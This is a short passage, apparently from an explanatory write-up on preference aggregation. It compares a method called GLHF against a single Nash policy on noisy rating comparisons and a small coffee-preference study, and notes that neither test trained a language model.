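These comparisons followed the ratings without noise, and the utility bound is infinite in that case. GLHF kept its lead over the Nash policy when the researchers added Bradley–Terry noise. The coffee study had only about 3,000 training comparisons, so the theoretical error bound would be too loose to be informative for a group with a fifth of the respondents. GLHF did far better than that guarantee, but on the coffees it only narrowly beat choosing at random, while the single Nash policy did worse than random for its worst-served group. Both tests used a fixed menu of responses, and neither involved training a language model.
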